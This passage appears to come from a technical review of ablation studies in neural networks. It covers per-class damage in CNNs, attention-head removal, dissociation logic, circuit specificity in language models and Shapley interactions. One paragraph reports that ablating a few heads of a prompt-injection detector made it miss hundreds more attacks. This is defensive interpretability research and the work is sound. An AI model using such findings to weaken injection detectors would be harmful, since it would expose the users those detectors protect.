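*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment but measured accuracy on each class separately. It used the convolutional networks AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on ImageNet or on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Ablating an AlexNet unit that is active on beds lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Ablating a unit that is active on waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units each caused a drop of over 10 points on at least one class when ablated.

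When every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop is the average of the class drops. In the invented table, removing P lowers accuracy on cats by 80 points and has no effect on the other classes. With four classes, the overall drop is 80/4 = 20 points, the same as for R, which lowers accuracy on every class by 20 points when removed. With 1,000 classes, the overall drop for P would be 80/1,000 = 0.08 points, while the drop for R would still be 20. P would then seem 250 times less important than R, even though removing it would harm cat recognition just as much as it did with four classes.

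Gains in other classes can hide even the 0.08-point overall drop. Without P, the network may stop mistaking some other images for cats, and if each of the other 999 classes gained 0.08 points, the overall drop would be almost zero. Zhou and colleagues did find small gains like these. For the bed unit, an overall drop of 0.2 points corresponds to a net loss of 0.2 × 365 = 73 points summed over the classes. Youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of those points, or roughly half, since the accuracies are rounded.

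Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units does less damage to overall accuracy. But when they measured the largest drop in accuracy that each removal caused on any single class, removing more selective units did more damage.

Taking the largest of many drops in class accuracy picks up chance variation. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so each image changes a class's accuracy by 2 percentage points, and among 1,000 classes a few may lose several images by chance. As a control, Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to a layer's activations, set one coordinate of the rotated version to zero, and rotated back, which removes a random mixture of units instead of a single one. The largest class drops were smaller for these random directions than for the network's own units, a difference that chance alone would not explain.

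Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, accept that the relation exists but call it relatively weak. They report a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude, which would mean that selectivity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the largest class drop. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. The choice of measure cannot explain all of the original result either. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each, so a 50-point drop in accuracy on one class would lower the average by 5 points, which is easy to notice.

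What activates a unit seems to be a better guide to which classes its ablation will harm than to how much harm it will do. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on units from three copies of AlexNet to predict which class each unit's ablation would harm most, using only measures of what activates the unit. It was right for 38 to 39 per cent of units from two other copies, compared with about 0.3 per cent for a random guess among 365 classes.

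### Profiles in a small network

In a very small network, single units can matter a great deal even on average. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units on MNIST, where it reached 94.6 per cent accuracy, and ablated each of the 20 units in the first layer. Five of them show how different the profiles can be:

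| Unit ablated | Overall drop (points) | Where the change fell |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | More than 80 points on each of 1, 4, 7 and 9, and about 30 on 6 and 8 |
| 3 | 25.4 | Several digits, but accuracy on 5 rose by 5.7 |
| 20 | 14.6 | Mainly 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 | Mainly 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | Little change anywhere |

Unit 19 is the easiest unit to describe and one of the less damaging to remove. The damage is limited partly because each digit makes up about a tenth of the test images. Removing a unit that helps with only one digit therefore can't lower accuracy by much more than ten percentage points, even if the network can't recognize that digit without it.

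Unit 6 and three others had little effect when ablated, and their incoming weights had hardly changed from their random starting values. Meyes and colleagues trained 20 more networks and found that, across all 400 first-layer units, ablation tended to hurt performance more when training had changed the distribution of a unit's incoming weights more. If training barely changed a unit, a small effect probably means the unit contributes little, but in a well-trained unit it could have another cause.

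A year later, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, compared selectivity with damage directly in convolutional networks trained on digits, cursive Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. They applied the selectivity formula twice, once to a unit's activations and once to the class-by-class changes in accuracy after its ablation. By the second calculation, P would score (80 − 0)/(80 + 0) = 1 and R would score (20 − 20)/(20 + 20) = 0. The units most active on a class, the units most selective for it and the units whose ablation reduced accuracy on it formed different groups. They concluded that neither activity nor the effect of ablation is enough by itself to show a unit's importance for the task. Their evidence is mostly a visual comparison of coloured maps of the units, so it is better support for the claim that the groups differ than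 for any estimate of how much. The second index also ignores the size of the damage, so a unit whose ablation lowers accuracy by a tenth of a point on one class and has no effect on the others scores 1, just like P.

### Concepts that many classes share

A unit's selectivity depends on what it is tested against, and the label that a network learns to predict may be the wrong thing to test. A unit that is active on snow would have modest class selectivity in a scene classifier, because snow appears in many kinds of scene, such as ski resorts and mountains. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, therefore compared units with 1,825 visual concepts, such as objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 1 per cent. A second model marked the regions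 that contained each concept. They scored the match between a unit and a concept by dividing the area where their regions overlapped by the total area the regions covered.

The network was VGG-16, trained on the 365 scene classes of Places. One of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched aeroplanes, although the training labels included "airfield" and "hangar" but no "aeroplane". On ImageNet pictures, a threshold on this unit's activation separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. This is good evidence of selectivity, since the pictures came from a different dataset, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the unit.

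Bau and colleagues set units to zero and measured how well the network could still tell one scene class from all the others, where chance was 50 per cent. They ranked the units on training images and tested the ranking on new ones. The four units that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts were active on snow, mountains, trees and houses.

| Units removed from the layer | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
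|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0 | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| The other 492 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

The intact network's accuracy on ski resorts is 31.4 points above chance. Removing four units eliminates more than half of that margin, and removing 20 eliminates almost nine tenths, while accuracy over all classes falls by only 0.7 points. The last row shows that 20 units, about 4 per cent of the layer, are nearly enough for this one class, which single ablations can't show. The pattern held on average over all 365 classes.

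Units that ranked among the four most important for many classes matched concepts more closely than units that ranked that high for one class or none. This fits the low correlations that Morcos and colleagues found. A unit that detects a part shared by many classes can have a clear description and matter to the network, yet score low on class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues had noted that they tested selectivity for classes and that selectivity for features might behave differently.

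Bau and colleagues also removed 20 units associated with trees from a network that generates images. This eliminated more than half of the tree pixels from pictures of churches, and the network filled in the parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden. The effect of this ablation is visible in the images themselves, not only as a fall in a score.

### Training against selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, object that ablation can't settle whether networks need selective units at all. It removes a unit from a network whose training assumed that the unit would be there, and it can miss a property that several units share. They changed the training instead, by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

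loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. In ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, α = −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Accuracy fell increasingly as selectivity dropped below about 0.10. In another network, trained on CIFAR-10, a 2.5-fold reduction in selectivity did not lower accuracy, and a roughly 20-fold reduction lowered it by about 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest positive α tested.

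A network could reduce the selectivity penalty by spreading a class signal over several units, so that a weighted sum of them is selective even though no single unit looks selective. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted sum and found that its selectivity also fell as the penalty grew. In the last two convolutional layers, however, it hardly changed, so the penalty may have done little more than redistribute the signal there.

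These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues. A network that has a bed unit may need it to recognise bedrooms, even though a network trained differently recognises them without one. In a related result, Meyes and colleagues (2019) removed about 80 per cent of the filters in one layer of a large image classifier, then brought accuracy back to within 4 points of the original by retraining the later layers. An ablation measures what a finished network depends on, which can be much more than the task requires.

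### Removing attention heads

The easiest thing to observe about a transformer head is which tokens it attends to, but this too can be a poor guide to importance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* cites experiments by Serrano and Smith (2019) in which removing heavily attended tokens often made little difference, while removing tokens with little attention sometimes caused severe failures. These experiments measured the importance of tokens, so the importance of heads needs a separate test.

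Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed heads one at a time in an English-to-French translation model and in a BERT language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Removing a head significantly changed the score (p < 0.01) for only 8 of the 96 heads in the translation model's encoder, and for half of those the score rose. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 96 tests. The largest fall from removing any one encoder head was 0.53, from the intact model's score of 36.05.

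Michel and colleagues found that each of the 88 heads can be removed while all the others remain, which doesn't show that all 88 do nothing. When they removed heads cumulatively across the whole model, starting with those they estimated to be least important, the translation model could lose about 20 per cent of its heads and BERT about 40 per cent before performance dropped sharply. Redundancy between heads is one likely reason that removing many does more harm than removing one. The researchers also tried keeping only one head in a layer. This worked for most layers, but in the last layer that connects the French output to the English input, the score fell by 13.56 even with the best head in place.

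Removing a head had fairly similar effects on two test sets from different domains, with a correlation above 0.5 in both models. But a BLEU score is calculated over a whole test set, so it can hide concentrated damage, just as average accuracy can. A head that matters only for sentences with quotations would look dispensable if the test set had few of them.

### Language models since then

The averaging problem is worse for language models, because their inputs vary far more than pictures from 1,000 classes. Suppose a neuron matters for only one token in 10,000, and ablating it lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.9 to 0.01 in that case. The loss on that token rises by ln 90, or about 4.5, but the average loss rises by only 0.00045.

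Recent experiments usually report damage separately for each task, which avoids much of this dilution. Their results show the same pattern that Zhou and colleagues found. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* and *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, for example, the damage fell mainly on the targeted tasks. However, the researchers in both papers chose components for their contribution to a task, so neither paper tests whether the inputs that activate a component predict its importance.

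Earlier studies of that question in language gave mixed results. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2019 study by Dalvi and colleagues, in which ablating units selective for linguistic features did more harm than ablating less selective ones. They also cite Donnelly and Roegiest, who found ambiguous effects when they ablated a well-known "sentiment neuron".

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) tested a small transformer that detects prompt injection, text that tries to make a language model follow hostile instructions. They scored each head without ablating it, by combining how far its output moves the decision towards "attack" or "harmless" with how much it contributes to the residual stream. They then ablated the six heads with the highest scores on attacks that the classifier had caught. The classifier's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from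 0.912 to 0.898, and it missed 257 more attacks out of roughly 10,000.

Bouger and colleagues also ablated the six heads that scored highest on correctly classified harmless prompts. The classifier then missed 138 more attacks but misjudged only 9 more of the roughly 20,000 harmless prompts. If a head's contribution to a kind of input showed where it was needed, the damage should have fallen on the harmless prompts. The overlap between the two groups of heads may be part of the reason it didn't. Ablation may also have biased the classifier towards answering "harmless" whatever the prompt, since removing the heads chosen on attacks made it slightly better on harmless prompts.

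## Whether damage is specific to one task

If removing each of Bouger and colleagues' two groups of heads had harmed only the kind of prompt they chose it for, the results would have been a double dissociation. Neuropsychologists look for this pattern in patients with brain damage, and He and colleagues include it among the methods that could help people who study artificial networks. In a single dissociation, damage to part A impairs task X but not task Y. A double dissociation adds the reverse case, in which damage to part B impairs Y but not X. The usual argument from a double dissociation is:

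1. Removing A harms X and not Y.
2. Removing B harms Y and not X.
3. Therefore A and B have separate roles.

### What the pattern rules out

A single dissociation, in which removing component A impairs task X but not task Y, may only mean that X is the more fragile task. Suppose both tasks draw on a shared resource, of which the intact network has 100 units, and X needs 80 units while Y needs 40. Removing A leaves 70 units, so X fails and Y does not, even though A contributes the same thing to both. No component in this network could impair Y but not X, because any removal that leaves too little for Y also leaves too little for X.

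One shared resource can't produce a double dissociation, even without sharp thresholds, as long as having more of the resource never lowers a score. Let r_A and r_B be the amounts left after removing A and B. If the score on X is lower without A than without B, then r_A < r_B. If the score on Y is lower without B than without A, then r_B < r_A. A double dissociation would require both, which is impossible. The proof also covers cases where each removal harms both tasks, provided that removing A harms X more than removing B does, and removing B harms Y more than removing A does.

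The argument also doesn't require a point to mean the same thing on both tasks, since "A harms X more than B does" compares scores on a single task. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ran into this problem when it removed one attention head, attention block or MLP block at a time and compared the damage to a language model's comprehension with the damage to its production of text. The researchers later withdrew the index they had computed for each component, because nothing fixed the scale of one score relative to the other. For example, if a removal lowers comprehension by 2 units and production by 1, measuring production in units half as large makes the two drops equal.

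But ruling out a single shared resource doesn't establish that A and B do separate jobs. Suppose a network answers yes-or-no questions by comparing two scores. Component A always adds 2 to the score for "yes", component B always adds 2 to the score for "no", and the rest of the network adds 1 to whichever answer is right. The intact network is always correct. If A is set to zero, the scores on questions whose answer is "yes" are 1 for "yes" and 2 for "no", so the network gets all of them wrong. It still gets every "no" question right. Zeroing B does the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation, but neither component carries any information about the question. Mean ablation would show this, because it replaces each component's output with its average, which is still 2, so the network's answers would not change.

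### Evidence for the premises

The claim that removing components A harms task X needs a matched control, because removing any similar set of components might do as much harm. The claim that it doesn't harm task Y is harder to support, because the network may already have been failing at Y, the measure may be too coarse, or another component may have taken over. The test may also be too small. With 200 prompts and an accuracy of 90 per cent, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so a real drop of 3 points could easily go unnoticed.

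To show that damage is specific to one task, researchers need to test the difference between the two drops, not just each drop separately. Suppose accuracy falls by 6 points on X and 3 points on Y, each with a margin of error of 5. Only the first drop is distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the drops is 3 points with a margin of about 7, if the errors are independent, so it could easily be zero. Huang's specificity test compares this difference with the differences for random sets of heads.

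Even when both premises are well supported, the conclusion can be wrong, because it defines a component's role by a task, and a task usually requires many operations. A well-known experiment on a computer chip shows how large the error can be.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscientists' methods on a device that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and an Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to run the original games in simulation. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on, started each game, and recorded whether the system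 drew the first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

Forcing a transistor on replaces its state with a constant, so the experiment has some of the drawbacks of zero ablation. If a transistor is already on throughout start-up, forcing it on would have no effect, however much the chip depends on it. The test also stops at the first frame, so it can't detect a transistor that matters only later in the game.

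A transistor can be necessary for only one of the three games tested and still do a job that other games might need. Suppose one of the 186 transistors that stop a single game is stuck on, and Donkey Kong doesn't start but the other two games do. The transistor is part of a simple circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits, and that circuit works the same way in every program. The games differ in which instructions they run before the first frame. Perhaps Donkey Kong is the only one of the three that has by then added two numbers whose sum needs a particular carry digit. A fourth game that needed the same digit would fail too, so the transistor would no longer appear specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording make this point when they say that the finding is unlikely to generalise to other games.

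A double dissociation wouldn't prevent the error. Suppose disabling another transistor, which handles a different digit in the same adder, stops only Space Invaders. It would be correct to conclude that the two transistors have different roles, but those roles differ in which digit each transistor handles, and a correct description of them wouldn't include either game.

Jonas and Kording say their lesion experiment would have been more informative if they could have isolated one function, for example by making the processor carry out the same mathematical operation at every step. If the processor only added, the transistors whose removal gave wrong sums would be good candidates for parts of the adder. Jonas and Kording are less hopeful about removing larger parts. Destroying the whole graphics chip might roughly separate functions, but they don't think knowing where a function is located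 amounts to understanding how it works.

Researchers who study language models can choose the prompts, so they have some of the control that Jonas and Kording wanted. For instance, *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) describes a zero-ablation scan that measures accuracy separately on many small grammar tests. Each test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. Such a test is much narrower than a video game, though getting one point of grammar right may still take several operations.

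### Circuits for six tasks

Michael Li and Nishant Subramani compared damage across tasks for whole circuits in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. Their six tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic ("true and (false or true)"), indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of multiple-choice science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each task and model, they proceeded as follows:

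1. On each of 1,000 prompts, estimate how much every component contributes, and keep the top 10 per cent.
2. Define the task's circuit as the components that made this list on at least half of the prompts.
3. Zero the whole circuit and measure accuracy on 200 new prompts of every task.

They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the components and once with single MLP neurons. They estimated each component's contribution in two ways. EAP-IG is a form of integrated gradients, and relevance patching (RelP) uses a modified gradient that treats attention weights and some other quantities as constants.

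Li and Subramani asked how consistent and how specific the circuits are. For consistency, they measured reuse, the share of a prompt's list that belongs to the task's circuit. If a list has 20 components and 16 of them are in the circuit, reuse on that prompt is 80 per cent. For specificity, they compared the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit with the average loss when they ablate the other five tasks' circuits:

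specificity gap = drop from own circuit − average drop from other tasks' circuits

If addition loses 60 points when its own circuit is removed and an average of 58 when another task's circuit is removed, the gap is 2 points. Comparing against other tasks' circuits is in one respect a harder test than comparing against random components, because the other circuits also consist of components that matter for some task.

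| Components and method | Median reuse (%) | Specificity gap, zero ablation (points) | Specificity gap, mean ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Circuits of heads and blocks therefore recur from prompt to prompt but are barely specific to their tasks. Circuits of neurons are fairly specific, though they cover only a small part of what matters on any one prompt. Mean ablation shows the same pattern. For heads and blocks, the accuracy drops under the two kinds of ablation correlated at 0.97.

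Li and Subramani also ablated matched controls, random sets from outside the circuit with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. Ablating the circuit usually reduced accuracy more. For heads and blocks, the extra loss averaged 56 per cent of the intact accuracy with EAP-IG but only 11 per cent with RelP. For neurons, it was about half of the intact accuracy with either method.

However, some of these controls can't have been well matched. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contains all of the model's 28 MLP blocks, which leaves none for a control drawn from outside the circuit. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit contains about 24 of the 26 MLP blocks. Part of the extra damage may therefore occur only because MLP blocks matter more than attention heads.

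The specificity gap may also be so small because the circuits contain so many MLP blocks. The EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models include roughly 19 to 24 of the 26 blocks, whatever the task. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification are identical. Removing most of the MLP blocks would probably ruin performance on almost any task, so it makes little difference which task's circuit the experimenter removes.

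The RelP results fit this explanation. In the Gemma models, where RelP circuits contain no more than about half of the MLP blocks, the gaps are 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the Llama and Qwen models, where the circuits for most tasks contain more than half of the blocks, the gaps are between −1.0 and 1.1 points. The average gap of 5.4 points describes neither group well. Circuit size also matters. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1 per cent of components on each prompt, the circuit for addition was specific to that task in most models.

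Addition also stands out in a follow-up experiment. Li and Subramani compared pairs of stricter circuits, whose components appear on every prompt, and separately ablated the components that both tasks use and those that only one uses. For most tasks, ablating the shared components did the most damage, and ablating the exclusive ones harmed other tasks about as much as their own. But ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and only 25 per cent on the other tasks. This is a fairly clear single dissociation among heads and blocks that is not visible in the average gap.

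The circuit also depends heavily on the method used to find it. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. In these experiments, the heads and blocks in a circuit therefore varied more with the method than with the task. Before concluding from overlapping circuits that two tasks share a mechanism, it would be sensible to check that the overlap appears with more than one method.

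### Why neurons recur so little

If the lists of neurons were random, almost no neuron would appear on half of 1,000 prompts, so 4 per cent is far more than chance would produce. Low reuse therefore doesn't mean that the network solves each prompt in an unrelated way. The other neurons may depend on content that differs between prompts.

Indirect object identification offers the best evidence for this. Removing its neuron circuit leaves accuracy unchanged, which is an exception to the general result. Li and Subramani found the same with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, where ablating the 256 features in the task's circuit left accuracy at 100 per cent. Ablating the most important features of each prompt instead lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence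 template, while the features that select a name differ from example to example. If so, a researcher who looks only for recurring components would find those that represent the template and miss those that select the name.

Neuron circuits aren't completely specific to one task either. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neuron circuit eliminated accuracy on addition and reduced it by more than half on the three multiple-choice tasks. Ablating another task's circuit still reduced accuracy on these four tasks by roughly 26 to 31 per cent.

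### What shared components could mean

Li and Subramani suggest that shared components may perform operations that every task needs, such as retrieving stored facts or putting tokens into a form that later layers can use. They also suggest that whole heads and MLP blocks may be too coarse as units, because a block can represent more features than it has dimensions (superposition). A third possibility is general damage, meaning that the ablation disrupts the later layers in a way that has little to do with what the component contributes. All three explanations can produce a component whose removal harms every task, but they lead one to expect different results from further tests:

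| Test | General-purpose operation | Coarse unit | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate small parts of the component separately | The same parts matter for every task | Different parts matter for different tasks | The harm depends mainly on how much is removed |
| Insert the component's output from a matched prompt | One description predicts the change on every task | Each task needs its own description | Much less harm than with an artificial value |
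| Examine the errors | They fit one missing step | They differ according to which part is missing | The model produces broken text on many kinds of prompt |

The neuron results support the coarse-unit explanation for MLP blocks. Neurons are parts of those blocks, and different tasks have neuron circuits that hardly overlap, except for the two sets of science questions. But the neuron experiment also removes much less of the network. In Gemma 2 2B, an average neuron circuit has 2,242 of the model's 239,616 neurons, or about 1 per cent, while a circuit of heads and blocks can include nearly every MLP block. A fairer test would divide one shared block into parts of equal size, chosen for different tasks, and ablate each part in turn.

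Mean ablation gives similar results, which is evidence against one form of general damage, in which zeroing harms every task only because it removes constants that later layers rely on. But replacing 20 blocks at once might still cause a breakdown whatever the replacement is. One could check for this by comparing sets of components whose ablation causes equal disruption overall. *Reading Without a Reader* controls for severity this way, measuring disruption by how far each ablation shifts the model's next-token predictions. If two ablations shift the predictions equally but harm different tasks, severity alone can't explain the difference.

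Li and Subramani examined the three attention heads among the 17 components that all six EAP-IG circuits share in Llama-3.2-3B. The other 14 are MLP blocks, which they didn't analyse further. On 16 prompts per task, one head gave 76 per cent of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern called an attention sink. Another divided its attention between that marker and the prompt, including the answer labels of multiple-choice questions. The third attended mostly to the prompt, with 34 per cent of its attention on the digits in addition, 47 per cent on the truth values in Boolean logic and 47 per cent on the names in indirect object identification.

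The third head is a good candidate for a general-purpose operation, such as fetching whatever information the current task requires. But a head can attend to the digits without passing them on. An experimenter could test whether this head passes on what it attends to with the kind of swap described for Anna and Maria, changing one digit in addition and one name in indirect object identification.

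Overlap alone also doesn't show that the shared components perform the processing that two tasks have in common. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble those of people with a particular language impairment. The researchers searched for such sets on two tasks. In seven cases, the two sets for the same model and impairment had heads in common, but removing only the common heads never produced the impairment on either task. Only one of 18 sets produced the impairment on both tasks when removed, even though both tasks were supposed to measure the same impairment.

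### Evidence from larger models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Pengrui Han and colleagues found much clearer separation than Li and Subramani did for heads and blocks. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains. For each task, they selected the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the largest estimated contribution, replaced their activations with values from matched prompts, and measured accuracy on the other 45 tasks.

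| Neurons selected on a task in | Average drop on other tasks in the domain (%) | Average drop in other domains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Performance on each domain's tasks also dropped far more from losing that domain's neurons than from losing another domain's, so the results form double dissociations. The drops in the middle column are on tasks that Han and colleagues did *not* use to select the neurons, so the neurons' importance generalises to new tasks of the same kind, which is probably not true of a Donkey Kong transistor.

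The errors also differed. The models made grammatical mistakes but mostly kept their ability to reason when the researchers ablated language neurons, while ablating physical-reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. We wouldn't expect general damage to have such different effects. But the researchers judged the errors by reading examples, and a count of error types by people who didn't know which neurons had been ablated would be stronger evidence.

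Tasks in a domain also share vocabulary, so neurons that represent words for people might look like neurons for social reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which represents such words but can't do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, the analysis separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. This makes vocabulary a less likely explanation, although GPT-2 differs from the larger models in many other ways.

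Even so, "formal reasoning" covers arithmetic, logic and computer code, and the neurons could be needed for any of several operations that these tasks share. Finding out which operation requires tasks that differ in only one.

### Tasks that separate operations

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, built a set of arithmetic tasks with this aim. They prompted models to calculate 2 * 1 + 3, to calculate the same expression written in number words, to write the expression out in words without calculating it, and to convert an expression in words back into symbols. They compared these tasks with tests of grammar and word meaning, using EAP-IG on five models.

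The circuits for calculation were similar whether the numbers appeared as digits or as words. The circuits for calculating an expression differed from those for spelling it out, even though both prompts contained the same expression. Arithmetic circuits were largely separate from language circuits, even for two tasks that both involve working out structure: finding which part of an expression to calculate first and finding the main word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence.

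This seems to conflict with Li and Subramani's result for heads and blocks, although the two studies used the same attribution method and two of the same models. But Kisako and colleagues defined circuits as sets of connections between components, and two tasks can use the same MLP block while relying on different connections from it to later layers.

Kisako and colleagues also ran one task while keeping only the connections in another task's circuit intact, replacing the values on all other connections with those from a matched prompt. This tests whether one task's circuit is enough to perform another task, whereas Li and Subramani measured how much harm removing it does.

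The spelling task has a weakness. In the main experiments, only the first token of the answer counts, so the model merely has to turn "2" into "two". It would be surprising if that needed the same circuit as a calculation. The design is still useful, because the four tasks combine reading, calculating and writing in different ways. A scan that used all four could give each operation its own profile:

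| Operation a component might perform | Calculate with digits | Calculate with words | Digits to words | Words to digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading digits | harm | no harm | harm | no harm |
| Reading number words | no harm | harm | no harm | harm |
| Calculating | harm | harm | no harm | no harm |
| Writing digits | harm | no harm | no harm | harm |
| Writing number words | no harm | harm | harm | no harm |

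With only the first two tasks, a component that reads digits would have the same profile as one that writes them, and a researcher might call both "digit arithmetic" components. The two conversion tasks distinguish them. If removing a component harmed all four tasks, the component would match none of the rows, and the researcher would need to run the tests for general-purpose operations, coarse units and general damage.

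## Redundant and interacting components

A component can also match none of the rows because removing it harms no task, as with component C in the first invented scan. C may do nothing, or another component may do the same work, in which case a scan that removes one component at a time will miss both. An experimenter has to remove components in combination to tell these cases apart.

### Two invented networks

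Suppose a network's score depends on two units, A and B. The score is f(AB) with both units intact, f(A) or f(B) with only that unit intact, and f(none) with neither. In the either-or network below, one unit is enough for full performance, while the both-needed network requires both together.

| | Either-or network | Both-needed network |
|---|---|---|
| f(AB) | 10 | 10 |
| f(A), f(B) | 10, 10 | 2, 2 |
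| f(none) | 2 | 2 |
| Cost of ablating only A, only B | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |
| Cost of ablating both | 8 | 8 |
| Shapley values of A, B | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Interaction | −8 | +8 |

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it is a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the participants. To compute it, start with every component ablated and restore them one at a time. A component's marginal contribution is the change in the score when the experimenter restores it, and its Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders. In the either-or network, whichever unit comes first adds 8 and the other adds 0. In the both-needed network, whichever comes first adds 0 and the other adds 8. Each unit comes first in half of the orders, so all four values are 4. With n components, the formula is

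φ_i = (1/n!) Σ_R [f(S_R ∪ {i}) − f(S_R)]

where R runs over the n! possible orders and S_R is the set of components restored before component i.

The interaction between A and B is

I = f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(none)

which equals the two single costs added together, minus the cost of ablating both. For the either-or network this is 0 + 0 − 8 = −8, and for the both-needed network it is 8 + 8 − 8 = +8. Redundant units have a negative interaction, because losing both is worse than the single costs suggest. (Biologists measure the same quantity for pairs of mutations and call it epistasis.)

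The performance drops from ablating each unit alone correctly describe the intact network, which can lose either unit without harm in the either-or case and neither in the both-needed case. But they are a poor guide to what A and B contribute together. They make both units look useless in the either-or network, and they add up to 16 points in the both-needed network, where there are only 8 to lose. Shapley values always add up to the right total, f(all) − f(none), and they give credit to redundant units. However, they are 4 and 4 in both networks, and also in a network where each unit adds 4 points whatever the other does, so they can't distinguish these three cases. The interaction does distinguish them (it is 0 when the units add independently), but it doesn't show how much either unit contributes. If A also added 100 points by itself, the interaction would stay the same.

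The interaction also depends on the scale of the measure. Suppose the probability of the right answer is 0.1 with neither unit, 0.2 with either one and 0.4 with both. The interaction is +0.1 in probability but 0 in log probability, because each unit doubles the probability whether or not the other is there. The +0.1 alone therefore doesn't show that A and B have a special connection.

### When a second lesion undoes the first

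In the Sprague effect, first described in cats, damage to one brain region causes a deficit and damage to another region partly or completely reverses it. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found the same effect in a network small enough for them to trace the cause.

Fakhar and Hilgetag's network plays Space Invaders, one of the games from Jonas and Kording's experiment. It has 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve of the neurons receive a compressed version of the screen, and six each represent an action. An evolutionary algorithm chose both the connections and their weights. The network scores 337 on average, compared with 1,652 for a human player and 148 for a program that acts at random. To remove a neuron, Fakhar and Hilgetag cut all its connections.

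In an initial single-site scan, removing the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than removing any other connection. Yet removing all of neuron 0, including that connection and its ten others, did almost no harm.

Neuron 0 represents the action "do nothing". Input neuron −4 excites it, and an inhibitory connection from neuron 0 to itself limits its activity. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 becomes so active that the network chooses "do nothing" far too often, and its score collapses. If the experimenter also cuts the connection from neuron −4, nothing drives neuron 0 any more and the score recovers.

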